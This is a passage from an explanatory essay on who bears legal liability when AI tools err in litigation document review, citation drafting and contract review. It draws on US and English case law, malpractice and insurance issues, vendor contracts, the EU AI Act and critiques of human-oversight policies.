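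Other recent guidance mostly applies existing duties in more detail. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) states that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for the work. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines for a firm's managers, its direct supervisors, its subordinate lawyers, and its vendors and automated systems. That division is useful in a case like Brandt's, where several people each did part of the job. Keckley's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* (2026) reports that a New York City Bar committee has called for a national framework within the Model Rules.

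Supervision is harder to assign when the software acts on its own. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* raises the question of who the supervising lawyer is when a system runs overnight with nobody watching. The State Bar of California's guidance requires more oversight as a system's autonomy increases and forbids software to file documents without a lawyer's approval, but it doesn't settle who the supervising lawyer is in that case. A firm can settle this for itself by naming someone before the run starts.

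Courts leave much less to judgement when it comes to citations. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each and wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* also describes a Kansas case in which a judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000. One had used ChatGPT, and the other three had signed without checking. New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to ensure that their court papers contain no fabricated material, according to Mondaq's *New York's Part 161*.

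Firms can also end up paying. In the *Jackson Hospital* bankruptcy in Alabama, a lawyer at one of America's largest firms filed invented quotations, then filed a motion to reconsider that contained more. The National Law Review reports that the court revoked her permission to appear in the case and the firm paid over $55,000 of the other side's legal fees.

### What Brandt and Norvale can recover

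Norvale can ask the judge to make Brandt, its lawyers or both pay the expenses that a violation caused, such as the cost of questioning the engineers again. In *Branhaven*, plaintiff's counsel promised documents before obtaining access to the client's email servers. The court held the client and its lawyers jointly liable for the defendants' fees and processing costs, according to Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*. The defendants could therefore collect the whole sum from either.

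If the email had surfaced after a judgment, Norvale could have asked the court to reopen the case for misconduct, but generally only within a year under Rule 60. Norvale usually can't sue Brandt's lawyers for negligence either, because they owe their duty of care to Brandt. So although Norvale suffered most from the missing email, it depends almost entirely on the judge in the original case for a remedy.

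Brandt can sue its lawyers for malpractice, but would have to prove that they fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer and that this caused it a loss. A breach of the conduct rules may be evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't establish the claim. Causation is hard to prove because Brandt had no right to keep the email from Norvale. If Norvale uses it to prove that Brandt knew of the defect and wins $6 million, Brandt can't recover the $5 million above the cap from its lawyers, because a perfect review would also have disclosed the email and probably led to the same judgment. Brandt may be able to recover only the sanctions and the cost of repeating depositions.

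The claim becomes much larger if missing the email also led Brandt to refuse a settlement. Suppose Norvale had offered to accept $2.5 million. Brandt's lawyers, unaware of the email, put the chance of losing on the issue of knowledge at 20%, which made the expected payment $2 million, so they advised Brandt to refuse. Brandt then lost $6 million at trial. If Brandt can prove that competent lawyers would have found the email in time, and that it would then have taken the offer, its loss is $3.5 million plus the cost of the trial. The firm would reply, with good reason, that even a careful review might have missed seven ambiguous words among several hundred thousand documents.

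A client can also lose a case because of its lawyer's conduct. American courts generally treat a lawyer's acts as the client's own. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* in 1962, when it upheld the dismissal of a claim because the plaintiff's lawyer had missed a conference. In *Flycatcher*, the default judgment was against the client. The National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026) reports that in *Ibach v. Stewart* the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a client's appeal and imposed more than $17,000 in sanctions because the brief relied on invented authority. The client may then sue the lawyer, but has to show that the lost case was worth something, and an appeal that would have failed anyway is worth very little in damages.

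### Vendors and insurers

If the software rejected the email, Brandt's firm may want the vendor to share the loss. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. At the earlier price of $50,000 for running the model, that cap would cover about 1.4% of a $3.5 million loss. OpenAI's terms for individual users have capped its liability at the greater of a year's fees or $100, and have included an instruction to check the output for accuracy. A lawyer who drafts a brief on a personal account may therefore have almost no claim against the company.

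A large client or firm could negotiate for more, such as a higher cap, notice before the model changes, or access to logs after an error, but few seem to do so. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely addressed AI. The search covered only publicly filed agreements, so private eDiscovery contracts could be better.

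Someone outside the contract isn't bound by the cap, and one insurer is testing the limits of that rule. In March 2026, Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois over what it says were at least 44 ChatGPT-assisted filings by a woman who had already settled her disability claim. It alleges interference with the settlement contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law, according to the National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026). The woman had dismissed her lawyers. When a lawyer does sign a filing, a vendor can easily respond that a trained professional reviewed the output and chose to use it.

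Malpractice insurance would normally cover a careless document review, but Brandt's firm can't assume that it will. Many American policies exclude fines and court sanctions, so the firm may have to pay the Rule 26(g) penalty itself. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. It was drafted for several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions cover, the category that includes malpractice insurance. In a law firm's policy, wording that broad could exclude claims over almost any modern document review, including one that failed because a person wrote bad instructions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued narrower generative-AI exclusions from January 2026, but those are for general business liability.

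No published ruling seems to have applied either exclusion to a law firm, and perhaps few lawyers' policies include them. English solicitors are better protected because their regulator sets minimum insurance terms and limits what insurers can exclude. An American firm should read its policy before it lets software make final decisions, and should accurately answer any questions about AI on its application form. If it answers falsely, it could lose cover even for a claim unrelated to AI.

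### When the error is a missed clause

Rule 11 and Rule 26(g) do not apply to the review of a commercial contract, because nobody certifies the contract to a court. Suppose the tool misses clause 31.4, the indemnity that undoes the supplier's liability cap. Brandt signs, and three years later it has to cover $4 million of claims against its supplier. If Brandt's own legal department did the review, Brandt has no outside firm to sue and bears the loss, less whatever small sum its contract with the tool's vendor lets it recover.

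If an outside firm did the review, Brandt has to prove what would have happened in the negotiation. The supplier might have refused to delete the clause, and Brandt might then have signed anyway because no one else could deliver compressors before summer. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court required clients to show that they would more likely than not have done better without the lawyer's error, even in a business deal. In England, under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a client who would have pressed for a better term needs to show only a real and substantial chance that the other side would have agreed, and the court reduces the damages to reflect that chance.

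If there was a 40% chance that the supplier would have given way, Brandt would recover nothing in California and about $1.6 million in England. Its claim might also come too late. New York's three-year time limit for malpractice claims normally runs from the mistake, even if the client discovers it later, although it can pause while the same lawyer continues to handle the matter.

### Leaders' duties in England

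English law puts more of the formal burden of disclosure on the client. Under the general civil rules, Brandt itself would sign a statement describing its search and certifying that it understood and had carried out its duty. Signing a false statement without an honest belief in its truth can be contempt of court. Brandt's solicitors still have to advise it properly.

The leading English ruling on lawyers and AI is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which decided two cases on invented citations together and discusses at some length who answers for them. In *Ayinde*, a pupil (trainee) barrister drafted and signed a court document citing five cases that didn't exist. In *Al-Haroun*, the client did the legal research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking.

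The court in *Ayinde* held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or rely on someone else who did. 11KBW (2025), the chambers whose barrister represented the law centre in the case, quotes the court comparing this duty to the responsibility of lawyers who rely on a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister. The judges also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical and effective measures so that everyone in their organisation understands these duties. At future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether they have taken those measures.

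The pupil's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the court chose not to start them and referred her to her regulator again. It also asked the regulator to examine whether her supervisors had met their obligations and whether she was competent to do the work they gave her. *Ayinde* therefore reaches more senior lawyers than most American sanctions orders do. The court didn't specify which measures would count as effective, so the amount of supervision required is still a matter of judgement. Pinsent Masons, the firm criticised in *Cork v Smith*, has since referred itself to the solicitors' regulator, according to Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech’s Fault?*.

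### The limits of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes in its list of high-risk uses AI that judicial authorities, or people acting for them, use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so it could include an arbitrator's use of AI to weigh the evidence about Brandt's compressors. It would not cover a law firm's use of AI to sort Brandt's emails or review its contract, because the firm works for a party and doesn't decide the dispute.

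The Act originally applied its high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, moves the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. A separate provision on AI literacy, in effect since February 2025, requires organisations that use AI to see that their staff understand it well enough. The Commission proposed softening that duty, which in either form doesn't specify how many documents a lawyer should sample. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software from 9 December 2026, doesn't help a company in Brandt's position either, because only natural persons can claim under it.

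Unlike American lawyers' rules, the high-risk rules require that the people overseeing a system be equipped to do so. The provider has to design the system so that they can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. The organisation using it has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Rule 26(g) puts the duty on whoever signs, even if that person could do little about the tool.

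### Whether the signer could have prevented it

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish made a similar criticism in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in accidents involving automated systems, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies. Green argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed software look safe and move responsibility from the institutions that chose it to the staff who use it.

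The criticism is weak for invented citations, because any of the three Kansas lawyers who signed without checking could have looked up the cases in a few minutes. Michele DeStefano, a law professor quoted by Mondaq, calls much of this "just bad lawyering", which seems right.

This argument has more force for the March email. Brandt's senior associate could have read every document the tool flagged without seeing the email, and a random sample of 400 documents would almost certainly have missed it too. Rule 26(g) allows for this on paper, because it requires a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect result. But a judge will examine the review already knowing about the damaging email, which makes it easy to think that any competent lawyer would have found it. The senior associate may also have had no say in the search terms, the choice of tool or the budget for sampling. If the partner controlled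 all of those, sanctioning only the signer would be a fairly clear example of Elish's crumple zone.

In *Ayinde*, the first judge criticised a paralegal at the law centre. The later court found that she had acted appropriately throughout, but it could establish this only because the client waived privilege over the relevant correspondence. If he had refused, the criticism might well have stood.

The usual reply is that lawyers have always answered for juniors whose work they didn't redo. The opioid study supports this comparison. Anyone signing for its human review would have relied on the 24 reviewers and their misleading recall estimate, and would have been as badly informed as a lawyer relying on a language model. If it is fair to hold a lawyer responsible for a proper process when people do the review, it is also fair when a language model does it.

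The analogy isn't perfect, though. A junior who finds "the summer thing" confusing can ask what it means, and has a licence and a reputation to lose. A model given bad instructions will apply them to every document in the collection, usually without flagging anything as unclear. But a firm can rerun a model on the same documents with better instructions in a day or so, which it can't do with 24 people. These differences seem to justify more testing before the review starts, but they don't relieve the lawyer of responsibility for errors.

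Liability probably gives firms a reason to build better checks against invented cases, because judges and opponents often expose them. The incentive is much weaker for missed documents. Suppose a wrongly withheld email would cost Brandt's firm $200,000 if it came to light. A sample large enough to measure recall within five percentage points costs about $25,000. Even if the sample were certain to lead the firm to the email, it would pay for itself only if the email had more than a 12.5% chance of surfacing otherwise, and many missed documents have a far smaller chance. A firm that considered only its own liability could therefore rationally skip the sample.

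Green's remedy fits this problem better than a larger fine would. He would make an institution show that its proposed oversight works before it relies on the software, instead of blaming the overseer afterwards. A law firm could do this by testing the instructions on a blind sample, showing the results to the person who signs, and giving that person the authority to delay the production if the results are poor. Brandt, which pays for the review and shares the risk of sanctions, could make this a condition of hiring the firm.
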